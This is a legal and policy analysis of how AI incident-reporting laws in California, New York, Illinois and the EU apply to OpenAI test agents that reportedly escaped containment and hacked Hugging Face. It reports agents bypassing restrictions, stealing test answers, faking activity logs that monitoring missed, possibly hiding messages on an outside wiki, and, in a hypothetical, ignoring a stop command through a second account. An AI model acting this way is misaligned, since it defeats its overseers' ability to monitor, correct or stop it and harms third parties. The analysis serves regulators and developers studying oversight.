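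One element requires the model to use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the agents might have done this, since they bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But the agents might simply have used every available means of solving the task, and public reports did not show whether they had tried to hide their actions.

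The August investigation weakens that doubt, because faking an activity log is a fairly plain way to deceive whoever reads it. OpenAI could still argue that the agents faked the logs to satisfy the test's scoring and not to get past the company's monitoring. It could also cite a talk its own staff gave at the Black Hat security conference in August. According to Küsters's summary of the talk in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concealment was not the main problem. Some of the models' recorded reasoning acknowledged that their actions were illegitimate, but the company could not pick out such passages among millions of records. This explains why the monitoring failed, but it isn't much of a legal defence. The statute's test is whether the model used deceptive techniques, and an agent can use them even if the monitoring would have missed its actions anyway.

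The second element requires the deception to happen outside a test designed to elicit it. KQED reads SB 53 as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking on a set task in a controlled environment and, as far as they know, OpenAI did not plan for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, since the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deception itself. If the exclusion covered every evaluation, a developer would never have to report what a model did during testing, which is when the most capable models are most likely to misbehave without their usual safeguards.

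The third element, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy, is that the manner of the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". They point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions. This breach did little harm, and they consider it far from mass injury or billion-dollar damage.

That reading is fair, but an event can meet the element without being a near-catastrophe if it shows that the risk has risen. The agents combined two of the listed routes to catastrophe in one episode. Hundreds of them also cooperated, and OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim, according to the Attorney General's complaint. A developer that had assumed its test environment would contain the agents should then have raised its estimate of the risk. On the other hand, the agents were seeking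 test answers, OpenAI had removed their usual safeguards, and nothing they did shows that they could cause $1 billion in damage. The deception limb therefore remains contestable, though the case for reporting is stronger than it was when Arnold and Llerena wrote.

They also object to how this part of the definition works. A developer has to establish whether a model was deceptive, and whether the event shows a higher risk, before it knows that it must file a report. Often only an investigation can settle those points, and the report is supposed to prompt that investigation. They propose wider triggers based on how much the authorities would learn from an event.

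New York's original definition of "safety incident" would have fit this case much better. The agents behaved in a way that no user had requested, and their escape from the test environment was a critical failure of technical controls. The remaining dispute would have been whether the breaches provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which could depend on whether the agents' conduct would be a crime if a human did it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably violate the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Under the current laws, a similar breach in 2027 would raise the same doubts in three states, and three agencies would have to resolve them.

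### What California's officials and legislators say

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a hearing of the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

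Snow's statement is the nearest thing to an official ruling, but it does not identify which element was missing. Snow also spoke about two weeks before METR and Redwood Research reported the faked logs, so the office was judging the deception part of the definition largely on what OpenAI had chosen to publish. The Attorney General, not the emergency office, enforces the law's penalties, and a court hearing a penalty case would probably give the office's view some weight without being bound by it. Still, a developer that followed the office's reading would have a good answer to an accusation that it hid a reportable event.

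The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was less reassured. She told the hearing that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds when the legislature passed it, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it now.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, seems to have become more critical of the law over the summer. In July, he told KQED that it was still strong but that the work was not finished. After the German case came out, he told Mission Local that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face incident because it had several triggers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024, and SB 53 was the compromise that followed. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down.

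Newsom's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated" as threats change. This is only partly true of the incident definition, because the law's yearly review does not have to cover it and changing it would take a new bill. Since the attack, OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have publicly called for the legislature to strengthen SB 53, but Mission Local reports no proposed wording.

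Mission Local writes that SB 53 did not cover the German wiki incident either. This is the outlet's reading, and Snow's remark at the hearing came before the takeover was public. The reading seems right for the three limbs that require harm. Whether the deception limb applies depends largely on why the agents used an outside website. There is an argument for deception if they were keeping their messages away from OpenAI's monitoring, but not if the wiki was merely convenient, because a model can go unnoticed without deceiving anyone. Nothing published so far settles what their reason was.

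### The Attorney General's lawsuit

On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about how carefully it tested them. The many cases it cites include Hugging Face, intrusions into foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. It also states that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

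The caption of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law, which begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisances, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a community at large. The caption does not cite SB 53, which is a separate part of the Business and Professions Code. The law firm O’Melveny places SB 53's penalty provision at section 22757.15. Press accounts give the same two grounds as the caption, and one of them, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), mentions no claim under SB 53.

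The caption does not completely rule out SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices and plaintiffs often use it to bring in breaches of other statutes. But the case is mainly about how OpenAI ran its tests and what it said about them, rather than a failure to file a report.

Bonta wants much more than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. A lawyer with those aims would probably choose nuisance and unfair competition even if an SB 53 claim were available, so the choice of laws doesn't show that Bonta agrees with the emergency office.

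OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the events and strengthened its safeguards.

Bonta's office had to issue subpoenas to obtain information, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered them with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". If SB 53 had made loss of control reportable without an injury, the state would have been entitled to at least a short account of each incident involving a frontier model.

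Attorneys general elsewhere have also had to ask OpenAI for information. Fifteen states demanded transparency from the company on 3 August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena three weeks later as part of an investigation into the hack, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

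OpenAI is also accused of breaking a separate SB 53 rule, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the allegation, made by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. OpenAI's framework commits it to assigning each new model a risk tier in four categories, one of which is loss of control. The Midas Project says OpenAI has released several models since May without publishing any tiers. OpenAI told *Fortune* it was confident in its compliance. The duty to follow a published framework doesn't depend on harm or deception, so the state might find it easier to enforce than the incident rules.

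### The reports that reached Brussels

On 7 September, two days after OpenAI confirmed the wiki takeover, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from the company. He added that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

The Next Web notes two gaps in what the Commission has made public. Regnier would not say when OpenAI sent the report, although Article 55 requires providers to report without undue delay, and no one has said which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. The second gap matters more for the definition. The takeover does not fit Article 3(49) well, because it is hard to call an abandoned website full of machine-written posts serious harm to property. It fits somewhat better under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed and which covers serious cybersecurity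 breaches. But The Next Web argues that a case with no theft and no concrete harm has no obvious reporting deadline under the Code either.

The filing is weak evidence about what "serious incident" means. OpenAI may have concluded that the takeover met the definition, or it may equally have filed as a precaution after the press reported the story, since filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

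In September the Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had sent no formal report on another event, the "RubyGems" incident. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* ("OpenAI did not report a security incident") presents this as a failure to do what the rules require, but also notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be. Without a ruling from the Commission, it is hard to say whether OpenAI failed to send a required report on RubyGems or sent one on the wiki that was not required.

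The AI Office has gone beyond waiting for reports on the Hugging Face breach by sending OpenAI a request for information. It also sent Anthropic a request about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office made both requests after finding that the documents the companies had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) broke the news on 14 October, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) gives the details. A request for information does not classify an event, so the Commission can pursue the case without deciding whether the breach was a serious incident.

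The Commission does claim power over these companies under the Act. Regnier said on 11 September that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, "EU threatens AI providers with model recall").

### Does Article 55 reach an unreleased model?

Küsters, of the European policy think tank cep, argues that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts work before release and the reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models already on the market. The model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, so there was no clear channel for a report to the AI Office. Küsters calls the gap structural, because developers run their most demanding tests before release, and wants the Commission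 to clarify how companies should report incidents from such tests.

In *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), Peter Wallich, a former staff member of the UK's AI Security Institute, similarly calls most existing regulation "fundamentally limited" because it does not cover models that companies use internally. This criticism fits the European rules better than California's. SB 53's definition does not require a frontier model to be on the market, and the state's threshold would have been just as hard to meet if the agents had been running on a public product.

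Unlike Küsters, Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act, though future incidents may not be.

The strongest argument that the exemption for work before release does not apply is that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, may already have been on the European market when the attack happened. OpenAI released it as a preview in June and made it widely available on 9 July, a week before Hugging Face announced the breach. However, OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it never released, and the Attorney General's complaint refers to "experimental versions" of OpenAI's models. An experimental version of a released model might count as the same model or as a different one. According to Cornelißen, the Commission has declined to say which model versions are available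 in the EU.

A second argument is that the exemption covers testing, and breaking into a real company's servers is arguably no longer a test. The exemption already excludes testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI would reply that it never intended to test in the real world, and that an accident during an exempt activity does not turn it into a different activity. It would have a point, but the odd result would be that a company has fewer duties when it loses control of a test than when it deliberately runs one outside the laboratory.

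Recital 115 and the Code's commitment on the entire model lifecycle also support covering events before release. Neither can override Article 2(8), but OpenAI signed the Code and would find it awkward to argue that its commitment applies only once a model is on the market.

If a future breach involved only unreleased models, the factual argument would not apply, leaving only the weaker ones. It is unclear whether the factual argument applies to the wiki, because neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said whether the agents there ran on a released model.

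Even if Article 55 applies, the breach would need to have caused one of the four harms in Article 3(49). Serious harm to property is possible but doubtful on the facts published so far. A breach of fundamental rights would be easier to argue if the agents had reached personal data. The Code avoids this difficulty because it treats cyberattacks as a kind of serious cybersecurity breach, and an attack lasting more than two days on a company that hosts much of the world's open AI software looks serious. However, the Code leaves the question of unreleased models to the Act.

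### The OECD monitor's label

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs an online monitor that classifies AI events in the news. Its entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* classifies the breach as an "AI incident", meaning an event that has led to harm, rather than an "AI hazard", meaning one that could plausibly lead to harm. The stated reason is that the attack disrupted critical infrastructure.

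The entry's summary and reasoning are marked as AI-generated, and it carries a notice that the monitor's information should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its members. The label should therefore carry little authority. The reasoning is also weak, because a platform for sharing AI models, though important to software developers, is not obviously critical infrastructure in the way that a power grid or a hospital network is. The types of harm listed in the entry, economic or property harm and harm to reputation, describe what happened more naturally.

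The OECD label "AI incident" is probably still right. It requires harm but sets no threshold comparable to the American ones, and an intrusion that a company has to detect, stop and clean up after is a harm to that company. According to the entry, the agents stole no customer data, which would remove one argument for a breach of rights under the EU definition but would not affect the OECD label.

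### Verdicts on the two cases

The table keeps what authorities have said apart from what lawyers, researchers and journalists have concluded.

| Event | Definition | Official position | Commentators' readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Critical safety incident (California) | Threshold not met, according to the Office of Emergency Services | Arnold and Llerena: three limbs fail and the deception limb is doubtful. KQED: the law excludes this kind of evaluation |
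| Hugging Face breach | Serious incident (EU) | No public classification; the AI Office has asked OpenAI for information | Küsters: probably outside the reporting rules. Herbosch: reportable |
| Hugging Face breach | AI incident (OECD) | None; the monitor's "AI incident" label is machine-generated and not an official OECD view | None cited |
| German wiki takeover | Critical safety incident (California) | None reported | Mission Local: not covered |
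| German wiki takeover | Serious incident (EU) | The Commission confirmed receiving OpenAI's report, but not its date or legal basis | The Next Web: no obvious reporting deadline, because no harm has been shown |

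## Reporting one incident to several authorities

When one death involving a frontier model must be reported to three states and to Brussels, the developer currently has to file each report separately. New York's reporting duties apply in addition to those under any other law, according to a commentary from IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. The state laws allow a designated federal report to replace the state one, but only once a state has made such a designation.

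A developer covered by all the regimes could work in four steps:

1. Record the facts once, in a single dated log that includes the hour at which the company learned each fact.
2. Test the facts against each law's definition, and write down when each definition seemed to be met.
3. File in order of deadline, drawing every report from the same log.
4. Update every authority when the account changes, including the ones that don't require updates.

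The log needs to start early. According to the recitals of the Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company becomes aware of it. Engineers should therefore copy the logs and the exact version of the model before they patch anything. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* shows a related legal duty for high-risk systems. A provider must inform the authorities before it investigates by altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Switching a dangerous system off should usually be compatible with that rule, but overwriting it with a corrected version might not be.

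### When each deadline starts

The deadlines run from what the company knows, so an incident that goes unnoticed for two months is not automatically late.

| Regime | Time allowed | Starting moment |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | The developer discovers the critical safety incident |
| New York | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it |
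| Illinois | 72 hours | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
| All three states, where an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers that risk |
| EU Code, critical infrastructure disruption | 2 days | The signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
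| EU Code, death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | Same |

The state rules come from the California text on the legal database Counsel Stack, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and Skadden's account of the Illinois law. The European periods are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which permits later filing only in "exceptional circumstances". Article 55 requires only a report "without undue delay", so a provider that hasn't signed the Code has no fixed deadline, although the AI Office would probably use the Code's periods as a benchmark.

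American deadlines are sometimes longer than the European one. A signatory whose model disables a power station has two days to tell the AI Office, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Within the United States, the gap between 72 hours and 15 days is larger than it looks because the two periods also start at different moments. The 15 days start when the company "discovers" an incident, which plausibly means knowing that there was one, while the 72 hours can start with a reasonable belief, before the company has confirmed anything.

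New York's law starts the 72-hour clock at a formal determination "or" at reasonable grounds for belief, so a developer could argue that it complies by filing within 72 hours of its determination, even if it had reasonable grounds a week earlier. That reading would make the reasonable-belief test nearly pointless, since a company could always postpone its determination. The Illinois law has only the reasonable-belief test, so the argument doesn't help a developer covered by both laws.

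Under the Code, a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough, so the company only needs to know that the model may have contributed to the harm, not whether it was out of control. If someone dies, the European deadline can therefore start running before the American ones. In the German wiki case, the date on which OpenAI's leadership learned of the takeover would matter a great deal if any of these deadlines applied.

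The developer must notify a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours, but only if a *critical safety incident* poses the imminent risk. If thieves steal a model's weights and announce that they will use it to attack a hospital tomorrow, the duty doesn't apply, because the theft isn't a critical safety incident until somebody is hurt, though any sensible company would still call the police. The duty is most useful when an incident has hurt one person and is about to hurt more. Since the notice goes to a different authority, the developer must still file the ordinary report.

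Article 73 will add another set of European deadlines once the rules for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027. Providers will have at most 15 days in general, 10 days for a death, and 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law. Within those limits, they must report immediately once they have established a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one. The deadlines run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" (an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital) becomes aware of the incident. It is unclear when the deployer's awareness starts the provider's deadline. If it always does, a hospital that learns of a death on Friday and tells the provider on Monday leaves the provider seven of its ten days. Providers could address this by requiring prompt notice in their contracts.

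### What a report must contain

A state report can be a single paragraph. The European one is a staged investigation.

| Information | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Yes | Start and end dates, or best estimates |
| Reasons the event meets the legal definition | Yes | No |
| What happened | A short and plain statement | The chain of events that led to the incident |
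| Whether it involved internal use of the model | Yes | No |
| Harm and victims | No | Yes, in the initial report |
| Model involved, and the material showing its involvement | No | Yes, in the initial report |
| The company's response, and what it recommends that authorities do | No | Yes, in the initial report |
| Root cause analysis | No | Yes, by the final report |
| Related patterns from monitoring, including near misses | No | Yes, by the final report |

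The deadlines have little to do with how much work a report takes. California gives a developer 15 days to write a few sentences, while the Code can require seven items within two days. The Code eases this requirement by letting a signatory record that it doesn't yet have some of the information, and by matching the level of detail to the severity of the incident.

The root cause analysis is the most demanding item. It must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Tracing a large model's outputs to these factors is hard even with complete logs.

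On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Its fields follow the Code's list. act legal points out that the form has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. A company should write the status and date at the top. The Commission has a separate template for high-risk systems.

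After the initial report, a signatory must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The Code treats an incident as resolved once the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The signatory makes the initial judgement, so it can keep an incident open for a long time, but it must keep sending updates. It must also keep its documentation for at least five years.

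The states permit an amended report but do not require one. If a developer corrects its account in Brussels in April and does nothing else, the three state agencies will still have the March version. That is why step four updates everyone.

A single log would contain everything these reports require if it recorded the Code's nine items, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The reasons need the most care because they differ between the state reports and the European one. Explaining why an event is a critical safety incident means drawing a legal conclusion about the company's own model, and the European form has no place for that explanation.

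### Who else may see a report

Officials can share incident reports with other officials even though the states exempt the reports from public records laws. California's emergency office and its Attorney General can send reports to the same kinds of recipients as Illinois officials can, including the federal government. Before sharing a report, officials in both states must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

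New York's office has more freedom to share reports. It can share them with "other governmental entities", which need not be in the state or even the country, and it may weigh the same risks but does not have to. It must, however, consider sending reports to the state's Attorney General.

An exemption from a public records law applies only to that law. If California forwards a report to a federal agency, the federal Freedom of Information Act governs requests for the agency's copy. That act also protects trade secrets, but a federal official would decide how the protection applied. The exemption also does not necessarily stop a court from ordering a company to produce the report in a lawsuit.

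In the EU, under the Code, the AI Office will treat information from signatories according to the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act. Paragraph 5 of that article allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries, where necessary and in line with international and trade agreements. They may do so only under confidentiality arrangements that guarantee adequate protection.

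The AI Office could therefore send a developer's report to an American regulator once the two had concluded such an arrangement. California's list of recipients does not mention foreign governments, so a report filed there could reach the AI Office only through the federal government, if at all. New York could probably send one directly. A developer can't be sure whether an authority will pass on its report, so it should write each one assuming that every other authority will read it.

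### A worked example: Monday 1 March 2027

Suppose a logistics company in Antwerp runs its warehouse cranes with an AI agent built on a developer's frontier model. On Friday 26 February 2027, a crane kills a worker. The company sends its logs to the developer, whose engineers open them at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March. The logs suggest that staff ordered the agent to stop and that it carried on through a second account, so the engineers suspect a loss of control. The same agent is still moving cranes in a warehouse near Chicago.

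The developer is a large frontier developer and has signed the Code. Its model is on the European market, and people use it in all three states. On the Monday, the evidence about the second account is strong enough for a reasonable belief, so every reporting period starts that day.

| Due | Filing | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | Emergency notice, because workers near Chicago may be in imminent danger | A police or public safety agency with jurisdiction there |
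| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | Critical safety incident report | New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | Critical safety incident report | The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Illinois Attorney General |
| Thursday 11 March | Initial serious incident report | The AI Office and, as applicable, Belgian authorities |
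| Tuesday 16 March | Critical safety incident report | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Thursday 8 April | Intermediate report | The AI Office and, as applicable, Belgian authorities |
| Tuesday 29 June | Final report, if the developer resolves the incident on Friday 30 April | The AI Office and, as applicable, Belgian authorities |

If the incident were still open in May, further intermediate reports would be due on 6 May and 3 June, and the final report would move back with the date of resolution. The four weeks run from the day the company actually files its initial report, so a developer that filed in Brussels on 4 March, the same day as in New York and Illinois, would owe updates on 1 April and 29 April instead of 8 April. Nobody files under Article 73, because the rules on high-risk systems don't yet apply.

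Different facts would change the European deadline. If the agent had also copied its own weights to an outside server, the Code's deadline for a cybersecurity breach would be Saturday 6 March, and a careful company would file on Friday 5 March. If the incident had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the deadline would be Wednesday 3 March, a day before the reports to New York and Illinois. If the worker had survived with serious injuries, the AI Office's deadline would be 16 March, the same day as California's.

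The American deadlines depend on how much the engineers knew. Suppose the logs on Monday showed only that a crane under the agent's control had struck someone, and the engineers found the evidence of the second account at 3 p.m. on Friday 5 March. The reports to New York and Illinois would then be due at 3 p.m. on Monday 8 March. The European deadline would still be 11 March, because the developer knew on 1 March that its model was involved in a death.

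In practice, a company that files anywhere in the United States should treat California's 15 days as running from that filing at the latest. The developer might also say that it didn't "discover" the incident, in California's sense, until its investigation confirmed the loss of control on Monday 15 March, which would make the California report due on Tuesday 30 March. That would be hard to maintain, because the definition is identical in the three states and by then the company would have told New York and Illinois in writing why the event qualified.

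### One internal trigger or several

A company can either use a single internal trigger or a separate one for each law. With a single trigger, it reports any event that might be reportable somewhere to every authority by the earliest deadline. With separate triggers, its lawyers check the event against each law and file only where required.

The single trigger is simple and protects against late reports. In the Antwerp case, every agency would receive the same account by 4 March. But the company would report more than some laws require, which causes problems beyond extra paperwork. The ruined medicine in the earlier example counts only under the European definition, so the company couldn't honestly explain to California why the event qualifies and would have to say that it probably doesn't.

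A company that files everything to be safe could also lose some confidentiality. California exempts from disclosure "a report of a critical safety incident" made under the section, and the wording in New York and Illinois is similar. A report of anything else may fall outside the exemption, though no court seems to have considered the point and the agencies would probably resist disclosure.

A filing can also be read as an admission. In the Antwerp case, the report to New York would state that loss of control of the model caused a death. If the worker's family obtained the report, they could quote that sentence in a claim for damages. According to act legal, it remains to be seen whether the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission will hold in practice. The reporting sections of the state laws contain no such assurance. According to IRMI, New York's law does preserve a large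 developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible. That helps the defence but does not keep the report out of evidence. The developer can reduce the risk by stating what it believes and on what evidence. For example, it could write that the logs available on 3 March give it reason to believe that the agent continued after a stop command, and that its investigation is not finished.

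Separate triggers avoid most of these problems but create others, most likely a missed short deadline. If the company's lawyers in California take the lead, they may spend ten days confirming what happened, which is well within California's deadline. By then the company is a week late in New York and Illinois, and each of those states could seek a penalty.

Separate teams may also write inconsistent accounts. One team might tell New York on 4 March that the agent ignored a stop command. A week later, another might tell the AI Office that a network fault kept the command from arriving, and a third might then tell California that there was no loss of control. Each team could be honestly reporting what it knew at the time, but an Attorney General who later obtained all three reports would see what looked like a company telling each regulator a different story. A single trigger doesn't remove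 this risk, because it pushes the company to file everywhere before it knows much. With or without a single trigger, the company would reduce the risk by keeping dated versions of one account and sending amended reports to all the agencies on the same day.

Fear of making a mistake shouldn't delay an early report much. Illinois forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the version of the bill on the Illinois General Assembly's site exempts a developer's good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. A first report that turns out to be mistaken should fall within that exemption, if the rule covers such reports at all.

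A mixture of the two is probably better. One broad trigger should start the log, the preservation of evidence and a countdown to the earliest possible deadline, while the company decides separately under each law whether to file. If an event clearly falls outside a law's definition, the company doesn't file under that law and records why. If there is real doubt, it files and states in the report that the classification is uncertain. The main weakness is that someone with authority to file has to be available at weekends.

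### Evidence on the cost of duplicate reporting

There is little evidence of how much money or staff time duplicate AI incident reporting takes. Regulators and law firms discuss the problem without giving figures, and two of the three state laws have not yet taken effect. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), the Commission acknowledges "reporting fatigue" in its draft guidance and describes how the AI Act limits overlap for high-risk systems. Energy and water companies, for example, already have to report disruptions to essential services within 24 hours under a separate EU directive. Under the draft, they would report again under the AI Act only if the incident involved fundamental rights, as when an AI system manages the power supply in a way that discriminates against poor areas.

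That solution shows that the EU considers overlap worth reducing, but not how large the burden is. It also doesn't help frontier model developers much, because Article 55 has no comparable rule.

Companies' own practices offer no better baseline for the cost of reporting. In a comparison from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no information on a serious incident reporting framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. California's law has since required large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, so the finding is out of date. But it does mean there is no public record of what reporting cost these companies before the laws applied.

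Once a company has written the European report, the three American ones add only a few paragraphs, which suggests that the extra cost of filing is small. Most of the effort probably goes into establishing the facts, which a responsible developer would do anyway, and deciding whether each definition applies. The second task grows with the number of laws, and it falls on the engineers and lawyers who are also trying to contain the incident during the first 72 hours. For a large frontier developer, this distraction probably matters more than the money.

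## How the federal equivalence clauses in California, New York and Illinois work

All three state laws have an equivalence clause, which lawyers often call a safe harbour, that can spare developers some of that duplicate work. Under the clause, meeting a recognised federal rule counts as meeting the state's, so a federal report can replace the state one. California wrote its version first, New York copied most of it, and Illinois kept the structure but set much stricter requirements for the federal rule.

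### California's clause, step by step

The clause is in subdivisions (h) to (j) of California's section on incident reporting, which Counsel Stack reproduces. It would work in this order:

1. The Office of Emergency Services finds a federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets two conditions.
2. The office adopts a regulation designating it.
3. A frontier developer declares to the office that it intends to comply with the state section by following the designated rule.
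4. The law then treats the developer as complying with the state section "to the extent" that it meets the federal rule.
5. If the developer breaches the federal rule, it also violates California's law.
6. The arrangement lasts until the developer revokes its declaration or the office revokes its regulation.

Under the first condition in step 1, the federal rule must set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" those in California's section, mainly the 15-day report and the 24-hour notice of imminent danger. The law doesn't define "substantially equivalent".

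The other condition is that the rule must be intended to "assess, detect, or mitigate" catastrophic risk. For example, a rule requiring power companies to report hacking might cover an attack by an AI model, but it would not qualify because its purpose would be to protect the power supply.

The clause uses the word "may," so the office doesn't have to designate anything. If a federal rule met both conditions and the office did nothing, developers would still have to report to California. Adopting a regulation usually involves public notice and a comment period, so a designation would probably take months.

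Each developer then has to opt in by sending a declaration. Following the designated rule without sending one doesn't count as compliance in California. The clause doesn't require the office to approve declarations, so a declaration seems to take effect as soon as the company makes it.

The phrase "to the extent" is ambiguous, which matters if the designated federal rule has nothing like the 24-hour notice and an incident puts somebody in imminent danger. The phrase might refer to how fully the developer follows the federal rule, in which case a developer that follows all of it has met the whole of California's section and doesn't have to warn the police. Or it might limit the benefit to subjects that the federal rule covers, in which case the 24-hour duty still applies. The first reading fits the grammar better, but a court would be reluctant to excuse a company that kept quiet about an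 imminent death. The office could settle the question by listing in its regulation the state duties that the federal rule replaces.

Once a company has declared, any failure to meet the federal rule also violates California's law. If the company files its federal report two days late, the California Attorney General could act even if the federal agency let the delay pass.

A company that must follow the federal rule anyway therefore gains little by declaring. It avoids a few sentences of state paperwork and having to decide whether an event meets the state's definition, but it also gives the state the power to enforce the federal rule against it. Declaring is most attractive when the federal rule is more lenient than the state's, with a longer deadline or a shorter list of events. The test of substantial equivalence is meant to exclude such rules, so a loose reading of it would mostly benefit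 companies that want to report less.

The office must revoke its regulation if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions, for instance because a federal agency extends its deadline from 15 days to 60. Until the office does so, developers that follow the weakened rule still count as compliant. A change in California's own law could also force a revocation, because the clause compares the federal rule with the current version of the state section.

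### Reports that California may never see

Under the clause, a federal rule can qualify even if it doesn't require any report to California. A developer that has declared could therefore report a death to a federal agency without also reporting it to the state.

Congress and federal agencies are very unlikely to write a rule telling companies to report to one particular state, so a clause that depended on such a rule would probably never apply. California could still have required developers to send it a copy of their federal reports, but it did not.

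The office's annual report covers only the incidents it has reviewed, so incidents that companies reported to a federal agency instead would be missing from the published figures. The Attorney General could punish breaches of the federal rule but wouldn't have the reports that show whether a company had followed it. A federal agency could choose to pass reports on, but California can't oblige it to. The state would still receive reports from members of the public and from employees who work on these risks.

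### Whether a voluntary document can qualify

The federal documents the office may designate include guidance, which is usually not binding. The clause also covers documents that state standards as well as those that impose them, and it refers to developers "meeting" those standards. This wording is good evidence that the legislature meant to include voluntary documents.

The argument against accepting voluntary federal guidance is that the federal standards must be equivalent to those that California *requires*. A document that leaves a company free not to report arguably requires nothing, however detailed it is. But a company gives up this freedom when it declares that it will follow the guidance, because any failure to do so then violates state law.

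A voluntary document can probably qualify, then, if it is specific enough for the Attorney General to tell whether a company has met it. The Attorney General could check compliance with "developers should report any loss of control to the agency within 72 hours", but not with "developers should consider how they would notify the authorities", because a company could meet the latter without ever reporting anything. This already matters in practice, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two other federal agencies published practices for handling incidents in AI training in October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes these practices as voluntary.

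### Withdrawing a declaration

A developer can revoke its declaration at any time. The clause sets no notice period or minimum term and doesn't require a reason.

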